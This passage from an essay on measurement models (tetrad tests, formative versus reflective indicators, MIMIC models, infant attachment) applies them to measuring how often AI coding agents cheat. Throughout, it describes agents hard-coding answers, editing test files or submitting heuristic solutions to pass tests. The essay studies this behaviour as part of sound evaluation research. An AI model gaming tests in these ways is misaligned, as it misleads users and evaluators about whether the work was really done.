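A tetrad is the difference between two products of covariances among four indicators, such as σ_12 σ_34 − σ_13 σ_24. If a one-factor model is true, both products equal λ_1 λ_2 λ_3 λ_4 Var(η)², so every tetrad for those indicators is zero. Bollen and Ting (2000), in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, use this to distinguish indicators that are effects of a latent variable from indicators that are causes of it. A latent variable does not constrain how its causes covary, so their tetrads are generally not zero. Tetrads clearly different from zero are therefore evidence against a reflective model.

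Substitutes pass the tetrad test because their covariances have the form c p_i p_j. Both products of covariances therefore equal c² p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4, and their difference is zero. Only the sign of c would have revealed the problem, and squaring c removes it.

For example, suppose that agents pursuing the goal choose among four means with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. On a single occasion, with goal strengths spread evenly, c is −0.25. The covariances are

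| | Means 2 | Means 3 | Means 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means 1 | −0.030 | −0.020 | −0.010 |
| Means 2 | | −0.015 | −0.0075 |
| Means 3 | | | −0.005 |

All three ways of pairing the four means give the same product, 0.00015, so every tetrad vanishes. Yet no one-factor model fits, because all the covariances are negative. The same is true if agents' preferences are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, because this changes c but not the form of the covariances.

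The test's result is correct in one respect, since the behaviors in this example are effects of the goal, not causes of it. But the test does not detect that local independence is false. An analyst can detect this by also checking signs. If the factor model holds, σ_12 σ_13 / σ_23 equals λ_1² Var(η) for any three indicators, so it cannot be negative. For the first three behaviors in the table, it is −0.04.

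The tetrads of real substitutes may not vanish. If agents that favor hard-coding also tend to favor heuristic solutions, those two behaviors will covary more than the formula implies. The test could then reject the one-factor model, but the analyst still wouldn't know whether the behaviors share a goal.

Sample size is a further difficulty. In Bollen and Ting's 1998 simulations, the test statistic departed further from its theoretical distribution when samples were smaller and more tetrads had to vanish. A battery of ten behaviors has 630 tetrads, and evaluators often have only a few dozen AI systems. To address this problem, Bollen and Ting developed a bootstrap version of the test, which estimates the distribution by resampling the data.

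### What happens when the correlations are positive

When c is positive, a one-factor model reproduces the covariances exactly, and the analyst has no warning that anything is wrong. The model still underestimates how much agents differ in goal strength. An agent's expected count for means i rises by n p_i as g goes from 0 to 1, so let the loadings have those values. The variance that the model assigns to the latent variable is then

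Var(η) = c / n² = Var(g) − E(g²)/n

The last term is the effect of exclusion, which makes the model underestimate how much the goal varies. If goal strengths are uniformly distributed, the model's estimate is 1 − 4/n of the true variance, where n is the number of occasions. With 20 occasions, it estimates a variance of 0.067 when the true value is 0.083, an underestimate of 20 percent.

Alpha underestimates reliability for the same reason. With two equally likely means and 20 occasions, alpha is 0.73, but the actual reliability of the total count (the square of its correlation with goal strength) is 0.91.

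When a factor model underestimates the variance of goal strength, it overestimates how strongly goal strength correlates with other variables. The model corrects these correlations for measurement error, and with substitutes it corrects for more error than the total contains. If goal strength truly correlates at 0.50 with an outcome, such as how often an agent lies about its work, and the outcome is unrelated to which means the agent uses, the model will estimate a correlation above 0.50.

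| Occasions observed | Share of the goal's variance recovered | Estimated correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 1.12 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 80% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.51 |

After five occasions, the analyst would at least notice a problem, because a correlation of 1.12 is impossible. The estimate of 0.71 after eight occasions is wrong by more than 40 percent but believable, so the analyst could miss the error.

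### Simulations of the wrong measurement model

Marketing and information-systems researchers have argued for two decades about how much damage a wrongly chosen reflective model does. *A Critical Review of Construct Indicators and Measurement Model Misspecification* (Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff, 2003) reports a simulation and a review of measures in marketing. The review estimated that 29 percent of the measures were modeled as reflective when they should have been modeled as formative.

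*Comparing reflective and formative measures* (Chang, Franke and Lee, 2016) describes a simulation in which Jarvis and colleagues generated data for five constructs (a construct is the thing a scale is meant to measure), one with formative indicators and four with reflective ones. They analysed the data as if all five were reflective and compared the estimated relationships among the constructs with the true ones. They concluded that even one wrong model could have "very serious consequences" for a study. In a later simulation, MacKenzie and colleagues found that estimates could be up to 400 percent too high or 80 percent too low.

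These percentages depend on the units of the latent variables. A latent variable has no natural unit, so the analyst has to choose one, often by setting one loading to 1. When Aguirre-Urreta and Marakas repeated the simulations in *Revisiting Bias Due to Construct Misspecification* (2012) and expressed the results in standard deviations, most of the apparent bias disappeared. Jarvis and colleagues replied that the consequences were "exactly as dire as previously thought" and had never concerned standardized estimates. Aguirre-Urreta and Marakas have the better case on this point because, as *Design Effects on Findings in Simulations Comparing Formative and Reflective Measurement Specifications* points out, a different choice of units could make the discrepancies as large or as small as one likes.

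Petter and colleagues, whose own simulations had also found large biases, conceded some points in their reply. They reran the case of two unrelated constructs and found effectively no bias from the wrong model. They also noted that their earlier work had reached false conclusions only when an outcome, rather than a cause, was wrongly modeled. But Aguirre-Urreta and Marakas had found that a wrong model of an outcome made relationships look too weak, even when standardized. Petter and colleagues added that a construct that is a cause in one study may be an outcome in the next, so researchers who reuse a wrongly modeled scale may run into the problem later.

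Chang and colleagues defended reflective models more strongly. They generated data that reflective and formative models fit equally well, with correlations of 0.50 between indicators, and drew a thousand samples at each of three sizes. The reflective model recovered the true relationships almost perfectly and always gave an acceptable solution. The formative models did worse in small samples. With 250 cases, 16 percent of solutions were unacceptable when the formative construct was a cause and 19 percent when it was an outcome. With 800 cases, the rates were 2 and 5 percent. *Empirical Agreement Between Formative and Reflective Measurement Models* (2015) also found that the two kinds of model can give very similar conclusions about how constructs relate.

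These results offer little reassurance to someone measuring a goal through substitutes. Jarvis and colleagues used indicator correlations from 0.10 to 0.70, and Chang and colleagues thought the lower values unrealistic for a reflective model. But substitutes can correlate at 0.10 or well below zero. Chang and colleagues also chose data that a reflective model fits, so their results can't show what happens when the model doesn't fit.

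With substitutes, a factor model can fit perfectly and still give wrong estimates, as the example with 20 occasions shows. Standardizing does not remove the error, because the estimates of 0.56 and 0.71 are already standardized. *Design Effects on Findings* reports a related effect in the marketing simulations: because reflective models correct for unreliability, they can magnify the correlations between other constructs in the analysis, more so the less reliable the indicators are.

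### Concluding that there is no common goal

The most serious error is to conclude that the thing one set out to measure does not exist. Developmental psychologists nearly concluded this about infant attachment in the 1970s.

Much of their evidence came from the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure that Ainsworth and Wittig introduced in 1969. An infant and its mother enter an unfamiliar room with toys, a stranger joins them, and the mother leaves and returns twice. Ainsworth's group meant the procedure to supplement long observation at home, but other researchers adopted it as a quick test, and many of them relied on counts of single behaviors. Coates and colleagues, who did such research themselves, acknowledged in 1972 that most of it tacitly treated attachment as a single trait.

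Masters and Wellman (1974) took that assumption seriously and tested it. In addition to the weak correlations between different behaviors, they pointed to the instability of single ones, for which Waters gives these counts:

| Interval between observations | Significant correlations of a behavior with itself |
|---|---|
| Successive parts of one session, ages 10 to 18 months | 30 of 64 |
| One day | 3 of 12 |
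| Four months | 6 of 16 |
| Six months to a year, ages 2 to 3 | 9 of 24 |

To Masters and Wellman, the behaviors lacked both the stability and the "functional equivalence" of measures of a single trait.

Masters and Wellman expected behaviors with the same function to occur together. In their reply, Alan Sroufe and Everett Waters drew the opposite prediction from functional equivalence, because they thought such behaviors could take one another's place. An infant might therefore change its behavior completely and still be attached in the same way. For instance, an infant that wanted to be picked up at 12 months might be content to show its mother a toy at 18 months.

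Their main evidence came from Waters (1978), who observed 50 infants in the Strange Situation at 12 and 18 months. Single behaviors were unstable, and only 4 of 28 correlations held over the six months. Waters also sorted each infant into one of three categories, secure, avoidant or ambivalent, by the pattern of its behavior, especially when its mother came back. When the infants were sorted independently at 18 months, 48 of the 50 fell into the same category as before.

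This shows that unstable behaviors can coexist with a stable pattern, but it doesn't prove that the behaviors were substitutes. Waters's own objection that the episodes were too short could also explain the result, because even perfectly stable infants would have had unstable scores if the counts were so unreliable. A category based on many behaviors across several episodes would be more reliable simply because it combines more observations.

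Unreliability is probably only part of the explanation. It seems likely that infants also changed which behaviors they used, as Sroufe and Waters argued. Waters found median alphas of roughly 0.5 for the somewhat longer episodes in his own study. If infants had not changed, a count with a reliability of 0.5 would correlate at about 0.5 with the same count six months later. In a sample of 50, a true correlation of that size would be statistically significant more than nine times in ten. Even if half of the behaviors were too rare to measure, many more than 4 of the 28 correlations should have been significant.

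The stable categories also don't show that infants differ in the strength of a single motive. Secure, avoidant and ambivalent are kinds of relationship, not amounts of attachment. Waters preferred to think of attachment as a system rather than a trait that causes behavior. Like a thermostat, the system adjusts behavior to keep the infant as close to its mother as the situation requires. The evidence therefore undermines the inference that weakly correlated behaviors have no common function, but it gives little support for measuring that function with one number.

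Waters also objected that Masters and Wellman, in their critique, had seriously considered only one explanation for a negative result, that the theory was wrong. Such a result could also mean that the measures were poor or that the study did not really test the theory.

Later research found the categories less stable than Waters had. *Attachment and Temperament* (Sroufe, 1985) reports that others replicated the stability over six months, but that infants in poor families often changed category. Those who changed from insecure to secure tended to come from families whose lives had become less stressful. This kind of change is not measurement error, because something outside the test predicts it.

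An Australian cohort gives a more recent estimate over a longer interval, from infancy to the preschool years. *Infant and preschool attachment, continuity and relationship to caregiving sensitivity* reports that 70 of 88 secure infants were still secure as preschoolers (80 percent), but only 32 of 73 insecure infants were still insecure (44 percent). Overall, 63 percent of the children kept their classification, compared with the 52 percent expected if the two classifications were unrelated. The longer interval partly explains why this is lower than the original 48 of 50, but that earlier figure is still a poor guide to how stable attachment is in general.

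The categories also predict less than they first seemed to. Waters wrote in 1981 that classifications at 15 months were strongly related to social competence at three and a half years. *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure* (Nivison, Caldo and colleagues, 2023) cites meta-analyses that found correlations of 0.19 with social competence among peers, −0.15 with aggression and other outward behavior problems, and −0.07 with anxiety and similar symptoms. It adds that publication bias may affect even these figures.

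## How do formative and causal-indicator models work, and what do they need?

Factor analysts make mistakes with substitutes because they assume that behaviors with a common goal must correlate positively. Formative models don't need this assumption because in them the indicators determine the thing measured, instead of the reverse. But the correlations among the indicators then no longer show how much weight to give each one, so the weights must come from another source.

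### Causal indicators and composites

Researchers often use the word "formative" for two different models, which Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, keep apart. The causal-indicator model is

η = Σ γ_i x_i + ζ

Each γ_i is the effect of indicator x_i on the latent variable η when the other indicators stay constant. The disturbance ζ (zeta) stands for all the other causes of η. A *composite* is a weighted sum of indicators:

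C = Σ w_i x_i

It has no disturbance, so anyone who knows the indicators and the weights can calculate it exactly.

A standard example is social interaction, with the time a person spends with friends, family, coworkers and strangers as indicators. An extra evening with friends increases a person's social interaction, but an increase in social interaction need not involve more time with all four groups. Bollen and Bauldry recommend such thought experiments for deciding whether the indicators cause the construct or the construct causes the indicators. In a causal-indicator model, social interaction also depends on things nobody recorded, such as online conversations, which go into ζ. In a composite, social interaction is only the weighted total of the recorded hours.

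Causal indicators must all fit the definition of one concept, while the parts of a composite don't need to have anything in common. Bollen and Bauldry give the example of combining age, sex and race to compare their joint effect with that of education. The coefficient γ_i of a causal indicator is a causal effect that should stay the same whatever outcome the researcher predicts, whereas the weights in a composite are only a convenient way to combine its parts.

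Bollen and Bauldry use the term covariates for variables that affect the latent variable but are not part of what it means. For coding agents, problem difficulty is probably a covariate. Difficulty is not a form of cheating, but hard problems give an agent more reason to cheat, so an analyst should control for difficulty.

### Why neither model restricts the correlations

In both equations the indicators appear only as inputs, so the analyst takes their variances and covariances from the data as they are. The variance of a composite of two indicators is

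Var(C) = w_1² Var(x_1) + w_2² Var(x_2) + 2 w_1 w_2 Cov(x_1, x_2)

The variance of η in a causal-indicator model has the same form, with Var(ζ) added. Both equations work for any possible covariance between two indicators. If everyone divides the same number of free hours between friends and family, the two indicators correlate at −1 and their total has no variance, which is correct because everyone has the same amount of social interaction.

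This freedom makes formative models attractive for behaviors that correlate weakly or negatively, but such correlations do not show that a formative model is right. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, criticizes researchers who infer from low internal consistency that their measures are formative, since badly designed reflective measures would also have low internal consistency. Bollen and Bauldry likewise take low or negative correlations as evidence of either causal indicators or poor "effect indicators" (their term for the indicators in a reflective model).

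Substitutes don't fit either description, because they are effects of a goal and may be excellent signs of it even when they correlate negatively with each other. Bollen and Bauldry mention in a footnote that correlated errors could remove the usual association between effect indicators, but they call this highly unusual, whereas we should expect it among behaviors that replace one another.

### Why a causal-indicator model needs outcomes

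A parameter is *identified* if the variances and covariances of the observed scores allow only one value for it. If the only data are two indicators of social interaction, time with friends (x_1) and time with family (x_2), the analyst has two variances and one covariance. None of them depends on γ_1, γ_2 or Var(ζ), so all values of these parameters fit equally well. More indicators don't help, because each one adds an unknown coefficient and no information about the others. *Formative and Reflective Measurement Models* (Singer, 2017) analyzes a purely formative model with two latent variables and four indicators. Of its 12 parameters, only the variances of the four indicators are identified.

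Now add an outcome y_1 that social interaction affects, such as the quality of a person's friendships. Let η have the same unit as y_1. Then

y_1 = η + ε_1 = γ_1 x_1 + γ_2 x_2 + (ζ + ε_1)

This is an ordinary regression equation with coefficients γ_1 and γ_2. The regression gives only the sum of the two error variances, so the analyst can't tell whether the unexplained differences in friendship come from unrecorded social interaction or from something else.

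A second outcome, such as general well-being, lets us separate them. Let y_2 = λη + ε_2. Regressing y_2 on the indicators gives the coefficients λγ_1 and λγ_2, and dividing these by γ_1 and γ_2 gives λ. If the errors ε_1 and ε_2 are uncorrelated, the covariance of the two outcomes is λ Var(η), and dividing it by λ gives Var(η). Subtracting the variance due to the indicators leaves Var(ζ).

For example, let all four observed scores have variance 1, and let the two indicators correlate at −0.25. Suppose the regression coefficients are 0.4 and 0.2 for y_1 and 0.2 and 0.1 for y_2, so that λ is 0.5. If the outcomes have a covariance of 0.15, then Var(η) is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.30. The indicators contribute

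0.4² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 × (−0.25) = 0.16

and the remaining 0.14 is the variance of ζ.

Statisticians call this a MIMIC ("multiple indicators and multiple causes") model. The model is testable because each indicator gives its own estimate of λ, and these estimates should agree. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) call this the proportionality constraint in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*. If social interaction affects well-being half as strongly as it affects friendship, the same must be true of time with friends and of time with family.

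Bollen and Bauldry fitted a MIMIC model to survey answers from 483 Americans. The causal indicators of perceived health were three questions about illness, hospital stays and disability, and the outcomes were people's ratings of their health and their satisfaction with it. Two of the causal indicators correlated at −0.23, because people who reported a hospital stay or disability in the past year were less likely to report one in the four years before. The MIMIC model still fitted well (chi-square 1.66 with 2 degrees of freedom), while a one-factor model of all five questions fitted badly (chi-square 61.39 with 5 degrees of freedom). But the three causal indicators explained only 19 percent of the variance in perceived health.

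The assumption that ε_1 and ε_2 don't correlate is easy to overlook. *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver* (Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom, 2015) points out that researchers rarely have grounds for it when the outcomes are just things they want to predict. For instance, good friendships may make people happier however much time they spend with others. If 0.05 of the covariance of 0.15 came from this direct link, the true variance of η would be 0.20 rather than 0.30, and the variance of ζ would be only 0.04.

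### A MIMIC model for the coding agent

In a diagram of a MIMIC model for coding agents, three boxes on the left represent how often each agent hard-codes, edits the test file and submits heuristic solutions. Curved lines join every pair of these boxes, which allows the behaviors to correlate in any way. An arrow runs from each box to a circle that represents the amount of cheating, and another arrow enters the circle for forms of cheating that nobody recorded. Arrows also run from the circle to two boxes on the right, which represent outcomes, each with its own error. The circle represents cheating because the three behaviors add up to cheating; whether behaviors can add up to a goal is a separate question.

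The outcomes should respond to cheating by any method. One candidate is the number of an agent's programs that pass the visible tests but fail a hidden set. Another is a reviewer's overall rating of how far the agent tried to pass without solving the problem, based on the complete record of each run. The reviewer should not know the hidden test results, because otherwise an honest bug could affect both outcomes and make their errors correlate.

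Edwards objects that identification forces researchers to add outcomes even when their theory includes none. Rhemtulla and colleagues argue that if the outcomes are good effect indicators, the causal indicators are unnecessary for measurement. This is right if there are at least three such outcomes, because they identify the latent variable by themselves. With only two, the causal indicators still help because they provide the estimate of λ. An evaluator with three good overall measures of cheating could use those as the measure and treat hard-coding and editing as explanations of cheating.

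### How the choice of outcomes changes the weights

A MIMIC model gives each indicator the weight that best predicts the outcomes. If the researcher chooses different outcomes, the weights can change, which changes the meaning of the latent variable. This is an example of *interpretational confounding*, which Burt defined in 1976 as a mismatch between the meaning a researcher gives an unobserved variable beforehand and the meaning it gets from the data.

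Suppose that two evaluators test the same coding agents. One uses the ratings of two reviewers who read only the submitted programs, where hard-coding is easy to see. The other uses the ratings of two reviewers who read only a log of changes to files, where edits to the test file stand out. Each pair of outcomes gives a different set of weights:

| Outcomes | Weight of hard-coding | Weight of editing | Agent that hard-codes 10 times | Agent that edits 10 times |
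|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of programs | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6 | 2 |
| Reviewers of file changes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 6 |

Both evaluators would call their latent variable "cheating", and both models would fit because the two reviewers in each pair respond to the same things. But the evaluators would disagree about which agent cheats more.

How much the weights matter depends on the correlation r between the indicators. If hard-coding and editing have equal variances, the two evaluators' weighted sums correlate at

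(0.24 + 0.40 r) / (0.40 + 0.24 r)

This is 0.87 when r is 0.56, 0.60 when r is zero, and 0.33 when r is −0.33, the value for two equally likely substitutes on a single occasion. The choice of weights therefore matters little for indicators that correlate well, but it can determine the result for substitutes.

Franke and colleagues found shifting weights in real data on 331 films. Their indicators were the power of each film's star, director and producer, and the latent variable was the attractiveness of the film's personnel.

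| Outcomes | Star | Director | Producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of screens in weeks 1 and 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Critics' and viewers' ratings | −0.05 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Short-term and long-term box office | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| VHS and DVD rentals | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The model fitted every pair of outcomes except rentals, where a powerful star increased DVD rentals but not VHS rentals. When Franke and colleagues used all eight outcomes together, the fit was very poor. Sampling error explains some of the differences between rows, but it is unlikely to explain why a producer's weight is −0.04 in one row and 0.31 in another.

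Even the sign of a weight can depend on the outcome. Antonoplis (2022), in *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, reports that in 2016 Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, while those with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. If researchers used votes to set the weights in a measure of socioeconomic status, income and education would get weights with opposite signs.

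### The dispute over interpretational confounding

Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, concluded from such problems that researchers should use reflective measures whenever they can. Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replied that the problems come from misspecified models. If the indicators really influence a single latent variable, and the outcomes depend on the indicators only through that variable, the γs will be the same for all outcomes, apart from sampling error and the choice of unit.

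The coding example supports Bollen's explanation of the problem. The weights differ because the model is wrong, since the reviewers respond to particular behaviors and not to the total amount of cheating. An evaluator could discover this error by putting one reviewer from each pair into the same model. The two behaviors would then imply different values of λ, 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33 for hard-coding and 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for editing.

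In their reply, *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?* (2007), Howell and colleagues said that such mistakes will usually be undetectable, so that different studies use the same name for different things. The example supports them on this point, since neither evaluator would have seen any sign of a mistake. This is because, as Franke and colleagues explain, two measures of the same thing will almost always satisfy the proportionality constraint, so they hardly test it. Outcomes that differ in kind test it better, but with a few dozen AI systems even they might not reveal moderate differences in the weights.

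Bollen and Bauldry later suggested that the two sides had been describing different models. The weights of a composite should change with the outcome, whereas the coefficients of true causal indicators should not. This distinction clears up the theory, but researchers still need data on several different outcomes to tell which model they have.

Most psychometricians seem to reject formative measurement. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* describes this as the majority view and names Bollen and Diamantopoulos as exceptions. *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) calls itself a "minority report". It answers seven common criticisms and argues that many of them come from confusing causal indicators with composites or from blaming causal indicators for problems that all indicators share.

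### Setting the weights in advance

An evaluator who has no suitable outcomes can choose the weights and calculate a composite. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (Muñoz, 2025) recommends basing the weights on theory and expert judgment. Rhemtulla and colleagues note that weights chosen this way can't cause interpretational confounding, because they don't depend on the outcomes. But Rhemtulla and colleagues would not call the result measurement, since indicators don't measure a sum that the researcher has defined.

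Edwards points out that the indicator with the largest variance can dominate an equally weighted sum. Suppose the number of heuristic solutions has a standard deviation of 5 across agents, the number of test-file edits has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Their sum correlates at 0.98 with heuristic solutions and only 0.20 with edits. Standardizing the scores first makes them contribute equally, but then one edit counts as much as five heuristic solutions.

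The wrong weights can also distort the relationship between a composite and other variables. When Bollen and Bauldry replaced the latent variable in their health data with an equally weighted index, the estimated effect on satisfaction with health fell from 1.82 to 0.86.

When behaviors are substitutes, their weights can come from the definition of the quantity being measured. If an evaluator wants to count the problems on which an agent pursued the goal of passing, each problem should count once, whichever means the agent used. If the agent uses only one means per problem, every behavior gets a weight of 1, no matter how common it is or what it correlates with. An evaluator measuring harm would need different weights, because editing a test file that other programmers rely on may do more damage than hard-coding one answer.

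This also weakens another of Edwards's objections to formative measures. Edwards compares a sum of distinct indicators to a survey item that asks for one rating of three different things, because in both cases nobody can tell what produced a high score. We also can't tell from a sum of hard-coding and editing which means an agent used, but that doesn't matter if we only want to know how often it pursued the goal.

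Errors in detection are harder to dismiss. Edwards criticizes formative models for treating their indicators as free of error, and evaluators of coding agents are unlikely to catch every case of cheating. If their software detects all edits to the test file but only half of hard-coded programs, an agent that switches from editing to hard-coding will appear to cheat half as often. Bollen and Bauldry address this problem by treating the true frequency of each behavior as a separate latent variable, but this generally requires at least two measures of each behavior.

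### Coverage of all the means

Without outcomes, the validity of a composite depends mainly on whether the battery includes every important means to the goal. Franke and colleagues quote Bollen and Lennox, who write that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct". Kruasom similarly notes that a composite's meaning changes whenever a researcher changes its indicators or their weights.

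Longer observation does not always make up for leaving a means out of the measure. The example again has two equally likely means, with goal strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. If agents have no preference between the means, hard-coding alone becomes a perfect measure of goal strength in the long run, because every agent uses it for half of its pursuits. With the strong preferences described earlier (α = 1), its correlation with goal strength never rises above 0.58, however many problems evaluators observe. An agent that has a very strong goal but nearly always edits the test file will look almost honest. The sum of both behaviors would reach a correlation of 1 in the long run.

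In a causal-indicator model, the error term ζ can include the effect of a missing means, but the remaining coefficients can still be wrong. Suppose that hard-coding and editing each add one unit of cheating, have equal variances and correlate at −0.33. If the evaluator leaves out editing, the coefficient of hard-coding falls from 1 to 0.67, because agents that hard-code more tend to edit less. Omitting a substitute therefore makes the remaining ones look less important than they are.

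Evaluators can't tell from the correlations among the behaviors in a battery whether one is missing, so they have to look for missing behaviors elsewhere, for example in complete records of runs in which an agent passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. They also have to leave out behaviors that don't serve the goal. An agent that spends a long time debugging may care a great deal about passing, but it may also just be careful, and counting debugging as cheating would penalize honest work.

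### The "any of these" rule

On a single problem, let x_i be 1 if the agent uses means i and 0 if it does not. When the means are mutually exclusive, the sum of the x_i is 1 if the agent pursued the goal and 0 if it did not. But some agents may both edit the test file and hard-code the answers, perhaps in case one of these fails. The sum is then 2, although the agent pursued the goal only once.

The alternative is to score whether the agent used any of the means:

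A = 1 − Π(1 − x_i)

The product is 1 only if every x_i is 0, so A is 0 if the agent used none of the means and 1 if it used one or more. For two means this works out as

A = x_1 + x_2 − x_1 x_2

The last term removes the double count. When the means are mutually exclusive, that term is zero and A equals the plain sum. No choice of weights in a composite can remove the double count for agents that sometimes use both means, because a weighted sum has no term for their joint use.

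The two scores can rank agents differently. Here are two agents that each attempt ten problems:

| | Used one means | Used both means | Sum of behaviors | Problems with any means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 problems | none | 6 | 6 |
| Agent B | none | 4 problems | 8 | 4 |

Agent A pursued the goal more often, but agent B has the higher sum. More data doesn't correct this if using both means is a lasting habit. Suppose half the agents always stop at one means and the other half always use both, regardless of goal strength. With unlimited observation, the sum would correlate with goal strength at 0.83, while the share of problems on which agents used any of the means would correlate at 1.

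Evaluators have to apply the rule to each problem before they average. An agent that hard-codes on five of ten problems and edits the test file on the other five has pursued the goal on all ten. Applying the formula to the two averages would give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 instead of 1, because it treats the behaviors as independent. Evaluators therefore need the results for each problem, whether they report this function-level score by itself or use it as an indicator in a factor model.

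The rule also doesn't suit steps in a single plan. An agent that finds the test file but leaves it alone hasn't cheated, so finding the file should not count as a means. When a means takes several steps, the evaluator can multiply the step scores, which gives 1 only if the agent completed every step, and then apply the rule to the product.

If agents use a second means only when they care a great deal about passing, the rule discards useful information, and the evaluator should record the number of means as a separate score. False alarms also accumulate in a long battery. If each of ten detectors wrongly reports cheating on 2 percent of problems, and their mistakes are independent, an honest agent will appear to have cheated on about 18 percent of problems. An evaluator who adds detectors to improve coverage therefore has to make each one more accurate.

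## Do the behaviors that serve a goal make up the goal?

Since a formative model accepts any correlations among its indicators, it is tempting to conclude that substitutes must be formative indicators of the goal they serve. The full argument is:

1. Substitutes correlate weakly or negatively.
2. Reflective indicators correlate positively.
3. So substitutes are not reflective indicators.
4. Indicators that are not reflective are formative.
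5. So substitutes make up or cause the goal.

If this were right, a coding agent's desire to pass the tests would consist of hard-coding answers and editing test files, or result from these behaviors, rather than cause them.

### Why weak correlations do not make substitutes formative

Substitutes do often correlate weakly or negatively, but the correlation depends on how long evaluators watch. In the earlier example with two equally likely means, the correlation is −0.33 after one programming problem and 0.57 after twenty. The argument would therefore make hard-coding and editing formative in a short study but not in a long one, even though the length of a study can't change what causes an agent's behavior.

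The claim that reflective indicators correlate positively conflates two meanings of "reflective". The causal meaning is only that the latent variable causes the indicators. The statistical meaning adds local independence, which Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) treat as the basic statistical idea of latent variable models in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. Positive correlations follow only from the statistical meaning.

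In the example with one programming problem, the goal causes both hard-coding and editing. Differences in goal strength therefore raise the covariance of the two behaviors by 0.021, but exclusion lowers it by 0.083, so their correlation is negative. This refutes the statistical model but not the claim that the goal causes the behaviors. One would have to refute that causal claim to conclude that the behaviors make up the goal.

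Measures that do not fit a reflective model are also not necessarily formative. Other models are possible, including one in which the goal causes behavior through a choice among means. Edwards calls low internal consistency "neither necessary nor sufficient" for treating measures as formative, since formative measures may by chance have the covariances that a reflective model predicts. Borsboom (2006), quoted in the blog post *Formative vs Reflective Measurement* (2011), lists four ways to relate conscientiousness to conscientious behaviors. The behaviors could be a sample from a larger universe of such behaviors, causes of conscientiousness, effects of belonging to a category of people, or effects of a continuous trait. Borsboom adds that psychological theory does not dictate the choice.

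The usual checklists offer a better case for the formative reading. They describe reflective indicators as interchangeable, so a researcher can drop one without changing what the rest measure, whereas dropping a formative indicator removes part of the construct. An evaluator who stops checking for edits to the test file loses information that checking for hard-coding can't replace, but the agent wants to pass as much as before, and the meaning of "wanting to pass" hasn't changed.

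### What happens when an evaluator forbids one behavior

If correlations can't settle the direction of causation, thought experiments about interventions may help. Edwards and Bagozzi (2000) recommend them in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures*. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* explains that in a formative model, changes in the indicators necessarily change the construct.

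Take a coding agent with a goal strength of 0.6 and no preference between hard-coding and editing. It attempts 100 problems under each of three conditions. In one, both means are available. In another, the evaluator locks the test file. In the last, an operator orders the agent to edit the test file on every problem. If the goal causes the behaviors and either means is enough, the expected results are:

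| Condition | Problems with edits | Problems with hard-coding | Total | Goal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both means available | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Test file locked | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Editing ordered | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.6 |

Locking the file leaves the goal intact and doubles the hard-coding. An ordinary factor model does not predict this increase. It has no arrow from one behavior to another, so under the model hard-coding should stay at 30 whatever happens to editing. Hard-coding would also stay at 30 if the agent had two separate habits and no common goal.

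A formative model doesn't predict the increase either, because it takes the behaviors as given and doesn't describe how one responds to another. It does predict that the thing measured will change when an evaluator forces a behavior up or down and the others stay the same. This is correct for the amount of cheating, which rises from 60 to 100 when the operator orders the edits, but not for the goal, because an order to edit files doesn't make the agent care more about passing.

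Ordering a behavior therefore separates the goal from the amount of cheating more clearly than forbidding one does. When the evaluator locks the file, neither changes, because hard-coding increases enough to keep the total at 60. That increase is the evidence for a common goal.

Symptoms in medical questionnaires give the opposite result. *Formative vs Reflective Measurement* summarizes Peter Fayers's work on measuring patients' quality of life. A patient can have a poor quality of life without having every symptom, but each symptom makes it worse. The answers could look much like data on substitutes, with one item high and the rest at zero. But if a doctor relieves a patient's pain, the patient's life improves, and there is no reason to expect nausea to replace the pain. The symptoms cause poor quality of life, whereas a goal causes hard-coding and editing.

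Causation can also run from behavior to goal over a longer period. If developers keep training the agent and reward it whenever the tests pass, successful edits might strengthen its goal of passing. A causal-indicator model could describe that influence, but the stronger goal would still be a cause of what the agent did next. Edwards and Bagozzi make a similar point about surveys, where a question may lead someone to form an attitude on the spot, but the attitude still comes before the answer.

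Thought experiments only show what a theory implies, so an evaluator has to run the test to learn whether a real agent behaves this way. Even then, the evaluator has to assume some of the causal chain. Edwards and Bagozzi describe studies in which people who received a switch that could stop an electric shock felt more in control. A researcher who uses the switch to show that feelings of control affect questionnaire answers has to assume that the switch changed those feelings. Similarly, an evaluator who tells an agent that test results no longer count has to assume that the agent believes it.

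### Edwards against Bollen and Diamantopoulos

Edwards thinks researchers should abandon formative measurement. One of the main reasons is that a cause must be distinct from its effect. If a construct is composed of its measures, each measure is part of the construct and can't cause it. This seems right for cheating, since hard-coding an answer is itself cheating rather than a cause of it.

Edwards also distinguishes a score from the thing it records. A person's income may affect their social status, but the number they write on a form does not. Similarly, an edit to a test file may cause trouble for other programmers, but a mistaken entry in the log of file changes does not affect the tests. On this view, every score is a reflective measure of what it records, even if what it records causes something else.

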